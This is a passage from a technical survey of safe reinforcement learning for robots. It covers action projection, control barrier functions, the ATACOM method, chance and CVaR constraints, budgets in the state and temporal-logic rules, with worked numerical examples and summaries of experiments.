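When actions are continuous, such as a speed or a steering angle, a filter can replace an unsafe action with the nearest safe one. This is action projection. Dalal and colleagues (2018), in *Safe Exploration in Continuous Action Spaces*, avoid the need for a full model by learning how the next cost depends on the action:

$$c(s') \approx c(s) + g(s)\cdot a.$$

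A neural network learns the sensitivities $g(s)$ from recorded transitions. If the cost may not exceed $C$, the nearest action that satisfies the linear model is

$$\tilde a = a - \lambda\, g(s), \qquad \lambda = \max\Big\{0,\; \frac{c(s) + g(s)\cdot a - C}{\|g(s)\|^2}\Big\}.$$

Suppose the cost is a robot's motor temperature as a fraction of the limit, so $C = 1$, and the action is the power sent to each of its two motors. The current cost is 0.7, the learned sensitivities are 0.8 and 0.6, and the policy proposes 0.5 for both motors. The model predicts a cost of 1.4, which is 0.4 too high. The filter reduces the two powers to 0.18 and 0.26, which lowers the predicted cost to exactly 1. With several limits, the formula is exact only if at most one is active.

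This correction is based only on the next step, and it depends on how accurate the learned sensitivities are. In the example of the braking car, the brakes hardly change the distance to the wall a tenth of a second later, so a limit on that distance takes effect too late. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning on the Constraint Manifold*, Liu, Bou-Ammar and colleagues (2024) consider it almost impossible to find a safe correction without prior knowledge.

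### A barrier in front of a wall

A control barrier function is a safety margin $h$ that may shrink only gradually. In discrete time, the filter requires

$$h(s_{t+1}) \ge (1-\eta)\,h(s_t), \qquad 0 < \eta \le 1.$$

For a slow robot that can stop at once, $h$ can be its distance from a wall. At 1.0 m with $\eta = 0.2$, the next distance must be at least 0.8 m, so the filter cuts a proposed move of 0.5 m toward the wall to 0.2 m. After that move, the next can be at most 0.16 m. After $n$ steps the distance is at least $0.8^n$ m, which is about 11 cm after ten steps and never reaches zero. With $\eta = 1$, the robot could drive right up to the wall.

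To find the smallest correction, the filter needs a model of the dynamics. Suppose the model is $s_{t+1} = f(s_t) + G(s_t)\,a_t$, where $f$ describes what happens without any action and $G$ describes the effect of the action. The filter solves

$$\min_{\tilde a}\; \|\tilde a - a\|^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad h\big(f(s) + G(s)\,\tilde a\big) \ge (1-\eta)\,h(s).$$

If $h$ is linear, this is a quadratic program (a quadratic objective with linear constraints), which standard solvers handle quickly. A nonlinear $h$ generally makes the discrete-time problem harder. The continuous-time version, which Liu and colleagues describe, uses only the gradient of $h$, so its constraint $\nabla h(s)\cdot\big(f(s)+G(s)u\big) \ge -\alpha(h(s))$ is always linear in the action $u$. Here the state changes at rate $f(s)+G(s)u$, and $\alpha$ is an increasing function with $\alpha(0)=0$.

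Choosing $h$ is the difficult part. For the car, which can brake at 8 m/s², $h = x - v^2/16$ works because full braking keeps this margin constant. At 30 m and 20 m/s the margin is 5, so at ten decisions per second the next margin must be at least 4. Keeping the same speed would reduce it to 3, so the filter brakes at about 4 m/s² instead. If the designer uses plain distance as $h$, the filter does nothing at 20 m/s until the car is 10 m from the wall, although the car needs 25 m to stop. Closer than 9.8 m, even full braking violates the constraint, and the quadratic program has no solution.

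### What the agent learns behind a filter

At 1.0 m from the wall, the filter shortens proposed moves of 0.3 m, 0.5 m and 5 m to 0.2 m, so all three earn the same reward. *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection* (Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues, 2025) calls this action aliasing. The agent gets no signal that 0.3 m is closer to a safe action than 5 m is.

The effect depends on whether the designer treats the filter as part of the environment or as the last layer of the policy. If it is part of the environment, the learning algorithm stays unchanged, but its value estimate must learn from data that all proposals the filter maps to the same action are equally good. If it is the last layer of the policy, training passes gradients through it. The executed action is $\min\{a, 0.2\}$, whose derivative is zero for every $a$ above 0.2. When a corrected action has several components, the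 gradient keeps only the part that runs along the safety boundary.

The usual remedy is a penalty proportional to the correction, $w\,\|a - \phi(s,a)\|$, so that a proposal of 5 m is penalized 48 times as much as one of 0.3 m. Markgraf and colleagues cite earlier work in which such penalties often led to better agents than constant penalties or none, and Bejarano and colleagues (2025) confirmed this on quadrotor hardware. In Markgraf and colleagues' own experiments, aliasing did more harm when the filter was part of the policy than when it was part of the environment. With suitable remedies, however, the policy version matched or outperformed the improved environment version across a range of tasks. A drawback of the penalty is that a policy that varies its actions at random can avoid corrections only by staying some distance from the boundary, even if the best safe action lies on it.

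The designer must also decide whether to store the proposed action, 0.5 m, or the executed one, 0.2 m, for training. If the designer stores 0.5 m, as Oh, Liu and their colleagues do, the data consistently describe an environment in which proposing 0.5 m moves the robot 0.2 m. If the designer stores 0.2 m, the data describe the real environment, but the policy did not sample that action, so a policy-gradient method that treats it as a sample gets a biased gradient. A method that learns action values can use these data, but they do not include the result of executing 0.5 m. Its value estimate for 0.5 m is therefore a guess, and Bellman updates can spread any error to other states.

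Cai, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *GUARDIAN*, store the executed action and keep unsafe actions out of the update. Their guarded version is

$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow r(s,a) + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{s'}\Big[\max_{a' \text{ safe in } s'} Q(s',a')\Big],$$

where $Q(s,a)$ estimates the return after taking $a$ in $s$. They prove that this update converges in a finite environment if every state has a safe action. In tests on three Atari games, an agent that filtered its actions but used an ordinary update learned at first, and then its score collapsed. Its time to first violation was about as long as that of the full method, so filtering kept its actions comparatively safe while its value estimates diverged.

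In practice, however, the guarded update doesn't match the filter exactly. The filter moves unsafe proposals to the boundary, but the algorithm averages over only the policy's safe proposals. If the policy proposes 0.5 m nine times out of ten and 0.1 m otherwise, the robot usually moves 0.2 m, but the algorithm computes the update as if the robot always moved 0.1 m.

The safety evidence is also limited. The agent still broke the rules in the game Seaquest, where the median time to first violation was 9,634 steps, compared with 4,156 for the best alternative. The convergence proof does not rule out violations, because safety depends on a rule, supplied in advance, for which actions are allowed in each state. The preprint looks unfinished, with two figure captions that read "ready to fill", and its score tables do not report the spread across runs.

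### Does a filter cost reward?

Oh and colleagues prove that a perfect filter does not lower the best return that a safe policy can achieve. Any policy that takes only safe actions passes through the filter unchanged, so the best return in the filtered environment is at least as high as the best safe return. It can't be higher, because every policy executed through the filter is safe. If training finds a policy within $\epsilon$ of the best in the filtered environment, that policy combined with the filter is within $\epsilon$ of the best safe policy.

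The theorem assumes that every run starts in the feasible set, rewards are bounded, and the dynamics and filter do not change. It compares the agent only with policies that never violate the constraint. It gives no convergence rate for training and does not guarantee that a neural network will find the best policy.

Most practical filters are imperfect and block some safe actions. The barrier with $\eta = 0.2$ blocks a safe move of 0.5 m. If reaching a point 0.5 m ahead earns 10 and $\gamma = 0.9$, the robot arrives on its fourth action instead of its first, and the value drops from 10 to 7.29. With $\eta = 0.5$, no value is lost. Projection methods usually also need a convex set of safe actions. A robot facing a pillar can steer left or right but not straight ahead, so a convex set has to leave out one side, which may be the faster one.

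Oh and colleagues tested two filters on a simulated car that had to either drive to a goal among pillars or circle quickly inside a square wall. Both filters used a safety value and an emergency policy learned in advance through reinforcement learning. The first filter checked only the learned value. The second simulated the proposed action followed by the emergency policy, and allowed the action only if the car stopped safely. If the simulation is accurate, an error in the emergency policy makes the second filter too cautious rather than unsafe.

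Over five runs per task, the simulating filter had no violations. The value filter had some, because its estimates contain errors, but fewer than either unfiltered baseline. On the goal task, both filters reached about the same return, and Constrained Policy Optimization matched that return only after much longer training. On the circle task, the simulating filter learned fastest and achieved the highest return. The violation counts exclude the filter's own training. The simulating filter could also predict the car's motion exactly, which is not possible with a real car.

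Adding a filter only after training can be much worse than training with it. Suppose the delivery robot has learned to cross the landing, and a new filter makes it stand still whenever it tries to. The robot keeps proposing the landing and never delivers anything, so its return is 0. If it had trained with the same filter, it would have found the corridor, which gives a return of 8.1. Oh and colleagues cite control studies in which a policy unaware of its filter repeatedly triggered corrections and oscillated, which is known as chattering. Their own experiments compare agents trained with a filter to agents without one. They do not test agents that receive a filter only after training, so they do not measure this loss.

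Removing the filter after training is also dangerous. A policy that has always trained with the filter may propose moving 5 m when it is in front of a wall, because the filter kept such proposals from causing harm. Oh and colleagues therefore prescribe the same filter for training and deployment.

### Reshaping every action

Liu and colleagues change the meaning of actions so that no correction is necessary. Their method, ATACOM, writes a constraint $k(s) \le 0$ as an equality with a slack variable $\mu \ge 0$:

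$$k(s) + \mu = 0.$$

The pairs $(s,\mu)$ that satisfy this equation form a surface, the constraint manifold. A robot that moves only along the surface never leaves the safe set. The agent's action therefore selects a direction tangent to the surface. The controller adds one term that cancels any drift towards the boundary, such as the approach of a moving obstacle, and another that returns the robot to the surface if an error moves it off.

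For a robot whose speed is directly controllable, with a wall at distance $\mu$, the controller multiplies the agent's command by

$$\frac{\alpha(\mu)}{\sqrt{1+\alpha(\mu)^2}}, \qquad \text{for example with } \alpha(\mu) = \beta\mu.$$

With $\beta = 1$, the factor is 0.71 at 1 m and 0.10 at 10 cm. With $\beta = 10$, it is almost 1 at 1 m and still 0.71 at 10 cm. Different commands produce different speeds everywhere except at the wall, which avoids most of the aliasing. A larger $\beta$ interferes less but requires a controller that reacts faster. In a test with a fixed obstacle, the robot never collided during training under any setting, but with the linear rule and $\beta = 0.3$ it did not reach its target in time.

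On a simulated quadrotor, ATACOM was safer than a barrier filter and coped better with disturbances. Liu and colleagues also used it on a real robot arm playing air hockey. A policy that scored on 87% of its shots in simulation scored on only 12% on the real arm. After about a day of further training on the arm (3,000 episodes), it scored on 71%, and the largest constraint violation during evaluation was close to zero. A planning method hit the puck harder but scored on 30%. Results from a real robot are stronger evidence for safe learning than results from simulation, but this arm had a known model and carefully designed constraints.

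### Where the guarantee ends

The barrier robot with $\eta = 0.2$ can still hit the wall if its model or sensor is wrong. Suppose the robot starts 1.0 m from the wall and the policy always proposes to drive at it. If a slope that the model omits pushes the robot 5 cm closer at every step, the margin follows $h_{t+1} = 0.8\,h_t - 0.05$, and the robot hits the wall on the eighth step. If instead the sensor overstates the distance by 10 cm, the robot hits the wall on the eleventh. A designer who knows that the push is at most 5 cm can limit each move to $0.2\,h_t - 0.05$, which makes the robot back away when it is closer than 25 cm. Liu and colleagues prove a related result for ATACOM, in which bounded disturbances cause bounded violations.

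They also measured the effect of missing information. In 1,000 episodes per setting, a simulated robot had to reach a target among ten obstacles moving in circles. The table shows how often it arrived in time without a collision.

| Top speed of obstacles, relative to the robot's | Exact obstacle velocities | Velocities estimated from noisy positions | Obstacles assumed to stand still |
|---|---|---|---|
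| 50% | 100% | 93% | 55% |
| 100% | 90% | 64% | 34% |
| 150% | 87% | 58% | 24% |

Errors in the model of the robot also affect safety and performance. In simulated air hockey, 0.1% of training episodes contained a violation when the model had the correct speed limit, mainly because the controller acted only 50 times a second and did not follow its commands perfectly. Violations were generally more common when the model overstated the robot's top speed, because the robot could not carry out the planned movements. When the model understated it, the robot was generally safer but scored less often.

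Perfect information does not prevent all collisions either, as the first column of the table shows. At equal speeds, collisions happened when several obstacles closed in and left no safe action. The constraint at each step was correct, but it did not keep the robot out of such positions. Liu and colleagues suggest designing better constraints, for instance with reachability analysis, which would bring the filter back to the feasible set. Without such constraints, the designer has to decide what the robot does when no action is safe. A barrier filter's quadratic program has no solution in that case, while ATACOM returns the action closest to satisfying the constraints, which may still end in a collision.

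## Limits on the probability of failure and on the worst outcomes

If several obstacles can close in on a robot at once, no policy may be able to rule out a collision. The designer can still limit how often collisions happen. A chance constraint does this for whole trajectories:

$$\Pr_\pi\big(s_t \notin U \text{ for every } t = 0,\dots,T\big) \ge 1-\delta.$$

A weaker requirement limits the probability separately at each step, so that $\Pr_\pi(s_t \in U) \le \delta$ for every $t$. With $\delta = 0.01$, a robot may have a 1% chance of being on the landing at each of 100 steps, but its probability of failing at some point in a run depends on how the violations are distributed. If the same 1% of runs have a violation at every step, it fails in 1% of runs. If the steps are independent, it fails in $1 - 0.99^{100} \approx 63\%$ of runs. If every run contains exactly one violation, at a uniformly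 random step, it fails in all of them.

The horizon $T$ also matters. If every step carries at least a one-in-a-million risk of failure, regardless of what happened before, a robot that runs forever will eventually fail, so no policy can satisfy a chance constraint without a time limit.

Chance constraints also make planning harder. Ayton and Williams (2018) point out in *Vulcan* that the best action in a state depends on the probability of failure in the rest of the policy. A robot that is allowed to fail in 1% of runs can't decide how much risk to take at the first junction until it knows how much it will need at the second. Their planning algorithm replaces the joint limit with a separate limit for each history, and meeting these separate limits is enough to meet the joint one. In three minutes, it found a policy for a problem with more than $10^{13}$ states.

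### The gradient of staying safe

Paternain, Calvo-Fullana and colleagues (2019), in *Safe Policies for Reinforcement Learning via Primal-Dual Methods*, saw no straightforward way to optimise a policy under a limit on the probability of failure when the environment is unknown, so they used a cumulative limit based on Boole's bound instead. Their theorem guarantees that this substitute problem has a solution if some policy fails with probability at most $\delta/(T+1)$. For a limit of 1% on failures in 100-step runs ($\delta = 0.01$, $T+1 = 100$), the guarantee therefore assumes that some policy fails in at most 0.01% of runs.

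Chen, Subramanian and Paternain (2022), in *Policy Gradients for Probabilistic Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, then gave an explicit gradient for the probability itself. Let $b(\tau)$ be 1 if trajectory $\tau$ contains no violation and 0 otherwise. A policy with parameters $\theta$ produces $\tau$ with probability

$$p_\theta(\tau) = \mu(s_0)\prod_t \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)\,P(s_{t+1} \mid s_t,a_t),$$

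and the probability of staying safe is the sum of $p_\theta(\tau)\,b(\tau)$ over all trajectories. Since $\nabla p_\theta = p_\theta \nabla \log p_\theta$, and only the policy's factors depend on $\theta$,

$$\nabla_\theta \Pr(\text{safe}) = \mathbb{E}\Big[b(\tau)\sum_t \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)\Big].$$

The agent can estimate the right-hand side from its own runs without a model. A safe run makes every action in it more likely, and a failed run changes nothing. Each action gets credit for the outcome of the whole run, not just for the rewards that follow it as in an ordinary policy gradient, because a violation at the first step makes the whole run a failure whatever happens later.

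The gradient estimate is very noisy when failures are rare. At a failure rate of 0.001, a batch of a thousand runs contains one failure on average, and 37% of such batches contain none. Every safe run reinforces the actions the robot took, and these random contributions cancel only on average. Replacing the weight $b$ with $b-1$ removes them without changing the expected gradient, because the sum of $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta$ over a run has mean zero. Only failed runs then contribute, so a batch without failures gives an estimate of exactly zero. Even estimating the failure rate to within 10% (one standard error) takes about 100,000 runs.

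An untrained policy has the opposite problem, because nearly all its runs fail and the original weight $b$ is almost always zero. Chen and colleagues addressed this in their 2023 paper by giving the action at step $t$ the weight

$$b_t \times \Pr(\text{no violation after } t \mid s_t, a_t),$$

where $b_t$ is 1 if the run has had no violation up to step $t$ and 0 otherwise, and a second learned function, the critic, estimates the probability. A run that fails at step 61 now still provides information about the actions before it. The critic can also assign a low probability to a near miss, although it has to learn from failures what a near miss looks like. Chen and colleagues prove that the new weights vary less than the old ones, but the proof leaves out the factor $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta$. They concede that lower variance for the full gradient is only an intuition.

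They combine this gradient with a Lagrange multiplier. If the robot must stay safe in 95% of runs and $\eta$ is the step size, a safe run lowers the multiplier by $0.05\eta$ and a failed run raises it by $0.95\eta$. These changes cancel out when one run in twenty fails. The safety guarantee applies to the average over all the policies that training produces, so it allows the swings that the delivery robot showed.

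In one test, a simulated spacecraft had to land without ever exceeding a speed limit, in at least 95% of runs. The other tests were navigation tasks from Safety Gym. In each test, the method that limited cumulative cost used a Lagrange multiplier.

| Method | Lunar lander: safety | Point robot: return | Point robot: safety | Car: return | Car: safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No constraint | 84.3% | 14.8 | 80.6% | 17.7 | 79.9% |
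| Cumulative limit | 89.0% | 5.6 | 89.4% | 7.9 | 89.4% |
| Chance constraint, with critic | 95.3% | 6.8 | 94.3% | 14.6 | 99.1% |

The chance constraint was safer than the cumulative limit on every task and earned more return on both navigation tasks. But the results vary widely, with a standard deviation of 30 percentage points for the car's safety under the cumulative limit. A 95% target also leaves many failures to learn from, so the lander test provides little evidence about failure rates near 0.001.

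*Chance Constrained Policy Optimization for Process Control and Optimization* (2020) describes another method, which tightens the original constraints by safety margins called backoffs. For example, a controller with a temperature limit of 100 degrees might train with a limit of 96. The algorithm searches for the smallest backoffs that still give the required probability of safety, at a confidence level the user chooses.

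### Limiting violations throughout training

Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning*, want every policy during training to stay close to the limit. Let $V(\theta)$ be the probability of failure minus $\delta$, so that a policy is acceptable when $V \le 0$. From a batch of runs, the algorithm estimates $V$, its gradient $g_c$ and the gradient $g_r$ of the reward. It then solves

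$$\min_\xi \; \|\xi - g_r\|^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \alpha V + g_c\cdot\xi + \frac{\beta}{2}\|\xi\|^2 \le 0,$$

and changes the parameters by $h\,\xi$, where $h$ is the step size and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are positive constants. The update follows the reward gradient as closely as the constraint allows.

An example is a policy with one parameter, $\alpha = \beta = 1$, $g_r = 1$, $g_c = 0.2$ and a failure limit of 5%. At a failure rate of 1%, the constraint cuts the parameter update $\xi$ from 1 to 0.146. At 5%, $\xi$ is 0 and the policy stops changing. At 6%, $\xi$ is $-0.059$, which lowers the failure rate. Above 7%, no $\xi$ satisfies the constraint, so the algorithm uses $-g_c/\beta = -0.2$, which is chosen only to reduce risk.

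With exact values and small enough steps, a policy that starts within the limit stays within it. For estimated values, Mestres and colleagues prove that with probability at least $1-Kp$, every policy in $K$ updates satisfies

$$V(\theta_k) \le (1-\alpha h)^k\,V(\theta_0) + \big[1-(1-\alpha h)^k\big]\,\bar c, \qquad \bar c = \zeta + \epsilon + \frac{(\sqrt{n}\,\zeta' + \epsilon)^2}{2\alpha(\beta - Lh)}.$$

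Here $\epsilon$ is the sampling error, $p$ is the chance that the estimates in one update miss by more than the bound allows, and $n$ is the number of parameters. The biases of the value estimate and of each gradient component are at most $\zeta$ and $\zeta'$, and $L$ limits how fast the gradient of $V$ can change. Thus, if the starting policy is safe, no later policy exceeds the limit by more than $\bar c$, and if it is unsafe, the excess shrinks towards $\bar c$. The proof assumes that the problem for $\xi$ has a solution at every update.

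The number of runs per update must be large enough for the estimates to be this accurate. For the value estimate, the condition is

$$N \ge \frac{2B^2\ln(4/p)}{\epsilon^2},$$

where $B$ bounds the size of a single run's estimate. With $B = 1$, $\epsilon = 0.01$ and $p = 0.01$, this gives $2 \times \ln 400 / 0.0001$, or about 120,000 runs per update. An error of 0.01 is tolerable for a failure limit of 5% but useless for a limit of 0.1%, and reducing it tenfold takes a hundred times as many runs. The guarantee also weakens with every update, and at $p = 0.01$ it is empty after 100.

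Estimating the gradient takes far more runs, because the number required grows with the number of parameters. The walking policy in the experiments has 40,960 weights between its hidden layers alone. If each gradient component is at most 1, achieving the same error and probability takes about 14 billion runs per update. The experiment used 2,048 simulated robots for 32 steps each, about as many steps as in 131 full episodes.

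### Humanoids and drones

Mestres and colleagues trained a Unitree G1 humanoid to walk, squat and crawl in simulation. While walking, it had to keep its base at least 0.67 m above the ground, limit its tilt and keep its centre of pressure within the area supported by its feet. While squatting, its base had to stay above 0.4 m, and while crawling, its base and head had to stay below 0.2 m. They also trained a small Crazyflie drone to reach changing targets while staying at least 0.1 m from obstacles and the edge of the arena. Each policy trained for 520 to 790 million steps.

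In their experiments, Mestres and colleagues replaced the chance constraint with a constraint on a smoothed cumulative cost, with $\delta = 0.1$ for the humanoid and $0.05$ for the drone. They report that the chance constraint itself tended to stall learning, possibly because its signal is so sparse. Constraining an undiscounted version of the smoothed cost would guarantee the chance constraint by Boole's bound. But with their discount factor of 0.99 and the humanoid's 500-step episodes, their formula gives an upper bound of about 3 on the probability of failure, which is uninformative because a probability can't exceed 1.

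Over five training runs per task, the method violated the constraints less often than PPO without a constraint, and the walking and drone policies earned comparable rewards. On squatting, it was safer than PPO with a Lagrange multiplier, with very similar performance, and it was safer and performed better than Constrained Policy Optimization. PPO with a fixed penalty did about as well when the penalty had the right weight, but that weight depended heavily on the task. The paper plots the violation rates but doesn't give the numbers. The policies then transferred to the real robots without further training, and the drone avoided two approaching obstacles, but these demonstrations don't measure a failure rate.

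Mestres and colleagues admit that their experiments don't meet the conditions on the number of runs and the step size. They also have no tight bounds on the biases of their estimates, and they call the guarantees loose compared with the safety they observed. The height limit in the crawling task changed during training, which the analysis doesn't directly cover. The evidence for the method is therefore mainly empirical.

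### The average of the worst runs

Under a chance constraint, a light scrape and a fall down the stairs both count as one failure. The conditional value at risk, or CVaR, accounts for severity by averaging the cost over the worst runs. If 95 of 100 runs cost 0 and the other five cost 20, the mean is 1, but the 95% CVaR, the average of the worst 5%, is 20. A policy that costs 1 in every run has the same mean and a CVaR of 1. If the five bad runs cost 2,000 instead of 20, the failure rate is still 5%, but the CVaR rises to 2,000.

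Sootla, Cowen-Rivers and colleagues (2022), in *Sauté RL*, give the formula that makes CVaR usable in learning. For a total cost $C$ and level $\alpha$,

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(C) = \min_\nu \Big\{\nu + \frac{1}{1-\alpha}\,\mathbb{E}\big[\max\{C-\nu,0\}\big]\Big\}.$$

In the example, $\nu = 10$ gives an average excess of 0.5, and $10 + 0.5/0.05 = 20$. If CVaR is at most $d$, at most a fraction $1-\alpha$ of runs can have a total cost above $d$, so a CVaR limit also implies a chance constraint.

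Chow and colleagues (2017) used a Lagrangian method for this constraint. For a 95% CVaR, such a method raises $\nu$ if more than 5% of runs have a total cost above $\nu$ and lowers it if fewer do. It raises the multiplier $\lambda$ while the estimated CVaR exceeds $d$ and trains the policy with a penalty of $\lambda\max\{C-\nu,0\}/0.05$ at the end of each run. With $d = 10$ and $\nu = 10$, each of the five bad runs has a penalty of $200\lambda$ and the other 95 have none. The policy therefore learns about the cost from only one run in twenty. The state must also include the running total of the cost, because the penalty depends on it.

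### A budget in the state

An almost-sure budget must hold in every run, apart from a set of runs with probability zero. Sootla and colleagues add the remaining budget $z_t$ to the state:

$$z_0 = d, \qquad z_{t+1} = \frac{z_t - c(s_t,a_t)}{\gamma}.$$

This is the remaining budget from the survey by Wachi and colleagues, in a form that the agent can update at each step. With $d = 1$ and $\gamma = 0.9$, one trajectory might look like this:

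| Step | Budget before the step | Cost | Budget after the step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.3 | 0.778 |
| 1 | 0.778 | 0 | 0.864 |
| 2 | 0.864 | 0.4 | 0.516 |
| 3 | 0.516 | 0.5 | 0.018 |
| 4 | 0.018 | 0.1 | −0.092 |

The budget grows at step 1 because discounting makes later costs count for less. At step 4 the robot exceeds the budget, and its discounted total cost reaches 1.054. Since costs are never negative, later steps cannot lower this total.

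The agent receives its normal reward while $z_t \ge 0$ and a large fixed penalty at each step once $z_t$ falls below zero. An infinite penalty would enforce the budget exactly. Sootla and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, the optimal values for finite penalties converge to those for an infinite one. With a finite penalty, the agent can still gain on average by risking a violation. If a shortcut adds 1 to the return but exceeds the budget in one run out of a thousand, the penalty must lower the return in that run by more than 1,000 to deter the agent from taking it.

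The method changes the environment instead of the learning algorithm, so it works with standard algorithms such as PPO. Because the budget is part of the starting state, training with random budgets can produce one policy for a range of budgets. But the agent still has to learn from overspending, and a positive budget doesn't mean it can finish safely. If a robot has 0.1 of its budget left and every way out of a room incurs a cost of 0.5, it has not overspent yet but is certain to.

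### Budgets that must hold at every moment

Some costs can be negative. A car with a 50-litre tank that burns 30 litres, burns another 30 and then takes on 40 has a net consumption of 20 litres, but it runs dry on the second leg. McMahan and Zhu (2023), in *Anytime-Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, therefore require the running total to stay within the budget $B$ throughout a run of $H$ steps:

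$$\Pr_\pi\Big(\sum_{t=1}^{k} c_t \le B \text{ for every } k \le H\Big) = 1.$$

Finding the best policy within a budget is NP-hard, which means that no known algorithm solves every case in time that grows only polynomially with its size. The proof uses the knapsack problem of choosing the most valuable set of items that fits a weight limit. At each step, the agent either takes the next item, with its value as reward and its weight as cost, or leaves it. The problem is hard even with one state, two actions and no randomness. With two or more budgets, even finding a policy that satisfies them is NP-hard, so unless P = NP, no efficient method can guarantee a policy that respects every budget and comes close to the best return.

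To keep the total cost within budget even in the worst case, McMahan and Zhu add the running total to the state and allow an action only if every cost it could incur fits the remaining budget. The method is efficient when the costs need few digits, because the total then has fewer possible values. If 30 jobs each cost a whole number from 0 to 10, the total can take at most 301 values. If their costs are 1, 2, 4 and so on, doubling each time, it can take over a billion.

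For other costs, McMahan and Zhu allow a small overrun, to $B+\epsilon$ or $B(1+\epsilon)$, and round the running total down to a coarser scale. With 30 jobs, rounding down to the nearest 0.1 after each job undercounts the total cost by at most 3. The resulting policy's return is at least that of the best policy for the strict budget. The method takes polynomial time if the largest cost is not too large relative to the problem's size or the budget. A designer who can't accept an overrun can plan with a smaller budget, but the return may drop sharply. With a budget of 97 instead of 100, for example, the agent has to refuse a valuable job that costs 100.

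### When a policy has to toss a coin

Suppose a robot may fail in at most 1% of runs. A shortcut is worth 10 but fails in 2% of runs, while a safe route is worth 8 and never fails. If the robot must always take the same route, it has to take the safe one. If it chooses by tossing a fair coin, it fails in 1% of runs and earns 9 on average. Randomisation helps here because the limit lies between the failure rates of the two routes. If a third route failed in 1% of runs and was worth 9.5, the robot would do better by always taking that route than by tossing the coin.

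McMahan and Zhu note that chance constraints and limits on expected cost typically require random policies, whereas anytime constraints never do. If a random policy satisfies an anytime constraint, every action it might choose must keep the run within the budget, so the agent can always pick the most valuable of those actions instead of choosing at random.

*Learning Chance-Constrained MDPs with Bellman Distributional Certificates* (2026) lets the policy depend on information about the trajectory as well as the current state, because the constraint applies to the full trajectory.

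## Constraints on the order of events and on whole trajectories

Suppose a hospital robot that has visited the isolation ward must pass through the disinfection station before it enters any other ward. Whether it may enter ward B depends on where it has been, so a set of unsafe positions can't express this rule. Including ward B in the set would stop the robot from ever delivering there, while leaving it out would let the robot enter without being disinfected.

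Linear temporal logic (LTL) can state such trajectory-level constraints exactly. $G\varphi$ means that $\varphi$ holds at every step from now on, $F\varphi$ that it holds at some step, and $\varphi\,U\,\psi$ that $\psi$ eventually holds and $\varphi$ holds until then. Let $i$ stand for "in the isolation ward", $d$ for "in the disinfection station" and $w$ for "in another ward". The rule is

$$G\big(i \rightarrow [\,(\neg w\;U\;d) \,\lor\, G\,\neg w\,]\big).$$

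After each visit to the isolation ward, the robot must stay out of the other wards, either until it reaches the station or for ever. If staying out for ever were not allowed, the robot would also have to reach the station eventually. *Automaton Constrained Q-Learning* (2025) relies on a general result that every temporal-logic constraint combines a safety part (what must never happen) with a liveness part (what must eventually happen). Under the stricter constraint, a contaminated robot that parks in the corridor for ever satisfies the safety part but violates the liveness part.

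### An automaton that tracks the rule

To check the safety rule, the robot needs to remember only whether it is clean, contaminated or already in violation. A finite automaton with these three states updates its memory whenever the robot moves:

| Present memory | Isolation ward | Disinfection station | Another ward | Elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | Contaminated | Clean | Clean | Clean |
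| Contaminated | Contaminated | Clean | Violated | Contaminated |
| Violated | Violated | Violated | Violated | Violated |

The next step is to combine the automaton with the environment. A state of the combined process, known as the product, is a pair $(s,q)$ of a position and a memory. If $L(s')$ is the label of the next position and $\delta$ is the table above, then

$$(s,q) \;\longrightarrow\; \big(s',\,\delta(q,L(s'))\big) \quad\text{with probability } P(s' \mid s,a).$$

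The rule is now a state-wise constraint that the memory must never take the value "violated". A policy on the product can send a clean robot from the corridor into ward B and a contaminated one from the same spot to the station. The failure flag for chance constraints is the same construction with a two-state automaton.

The agent doesn't need a map to do this. *Certified Reinforcement Learning with Logic Guidance* (2019) points out that the automaton can follow the labels as the agent moves, so nobody has to build the product in advance. But the labels have to be correct. If the station's disinfectant tank is empty and the robot still registers a visit, the automaton marks a contaminated robot as clean.

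The feasible set also changes. Suppose the only way from the isolation ward to the station is through ward B. A robot that enters the isolation ward can then obey the safety rule only if it never visits another ward. If the rule also requires disinfection, the robot cannot obey it after entering.

A ban on bad states can't enforce a liveness requirement, because a robot that has not yet gone to the station may still go later. *Cautious Reinforcement Learning with Logical Constraints* (2020) instead derives a reward from the automaton's condition for accepting a run, so that maximising the expected return maximises the probability of satisfying the formula. In *Automaton Constrained Q-Learning*, the agent receives a subgoal and a safety constraint at each stage of the task. For the contaminated robot, the subgoal would be to reach the station, and the constraint would be to stay out of the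 other wards.

### Several rules at once

If the hospital map has 400 positions, the product for one rule has 1,200 states, or 801 if all violations share one state. If the hospital handles several infections, each with its own isolation ward, station and rule, every rule doubles the number of states without a violation. Five rules give 12,800 such states, ten give 409,600 and twenty give about 419 million.

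Deadlines require more states. If the robot must reach the station within 60 steps, the memory "contaminated" splits into 60 memories, one for each number of steps left. Ten such rules give $400 \times 61^{10}$, or about $3 \times 10^{20}$ states. A shared deadline requires far fewer. *Probabilistically Guaranteed Satisfaction of Temporal Logic Constraints During Reinforcement Learning* (2021) adds the remaining time in the episode to the state. In a 200-step episode, one such clock is enough for all ten rules, which gives about 82 million states.

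A neural network needs only ten extra binary inputs for ten rules without deadlines, but it still has to learn what to do in the combinations that occur. For example, a robot that has rarely carried two infections at once has had little practice visiting two stations in a sensible order.

### A score for how well a run satisfies a rule

An automaton only reports whether a run has broken the rule. Signal temporal logic (STL) also measures by how much. Its basic statements have the form $h(x) \ge 0$ for some function $h$ of the state, and its operators carry time intervals. The robustness score $\rho$ follows the structure of the formula:

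$$\rho(h \ge 0,\,t) = h(x_t), \qquad \rho(\neg\varphi,\,t) = -\rho(\varphi,\,t), \qquad \rho(\varphi \land \psi,\,t) = \min\{\rho(\varphi,t),\,\rho(\psi,t)\},$$

$$\rho(G_{[a,b]}\varphi,\,t) = \min_{t+a \le k \le t+b} \rho(\varphi,k), \qquad \rho(F_{[a,b]}\varphi,\,t) = \max_{t+a \le k \le t+b} \rho(\varphi,k).$$

Suppose the robot must stay at least 0.5 m from every bed for the next four steps and come within 1 m of the station at some point during them. One run looks like this, with all values in metres:

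| Step | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distance to nearest bed | 2.0 | 1.1 | 0.7 | 0.9 | 1.5 |
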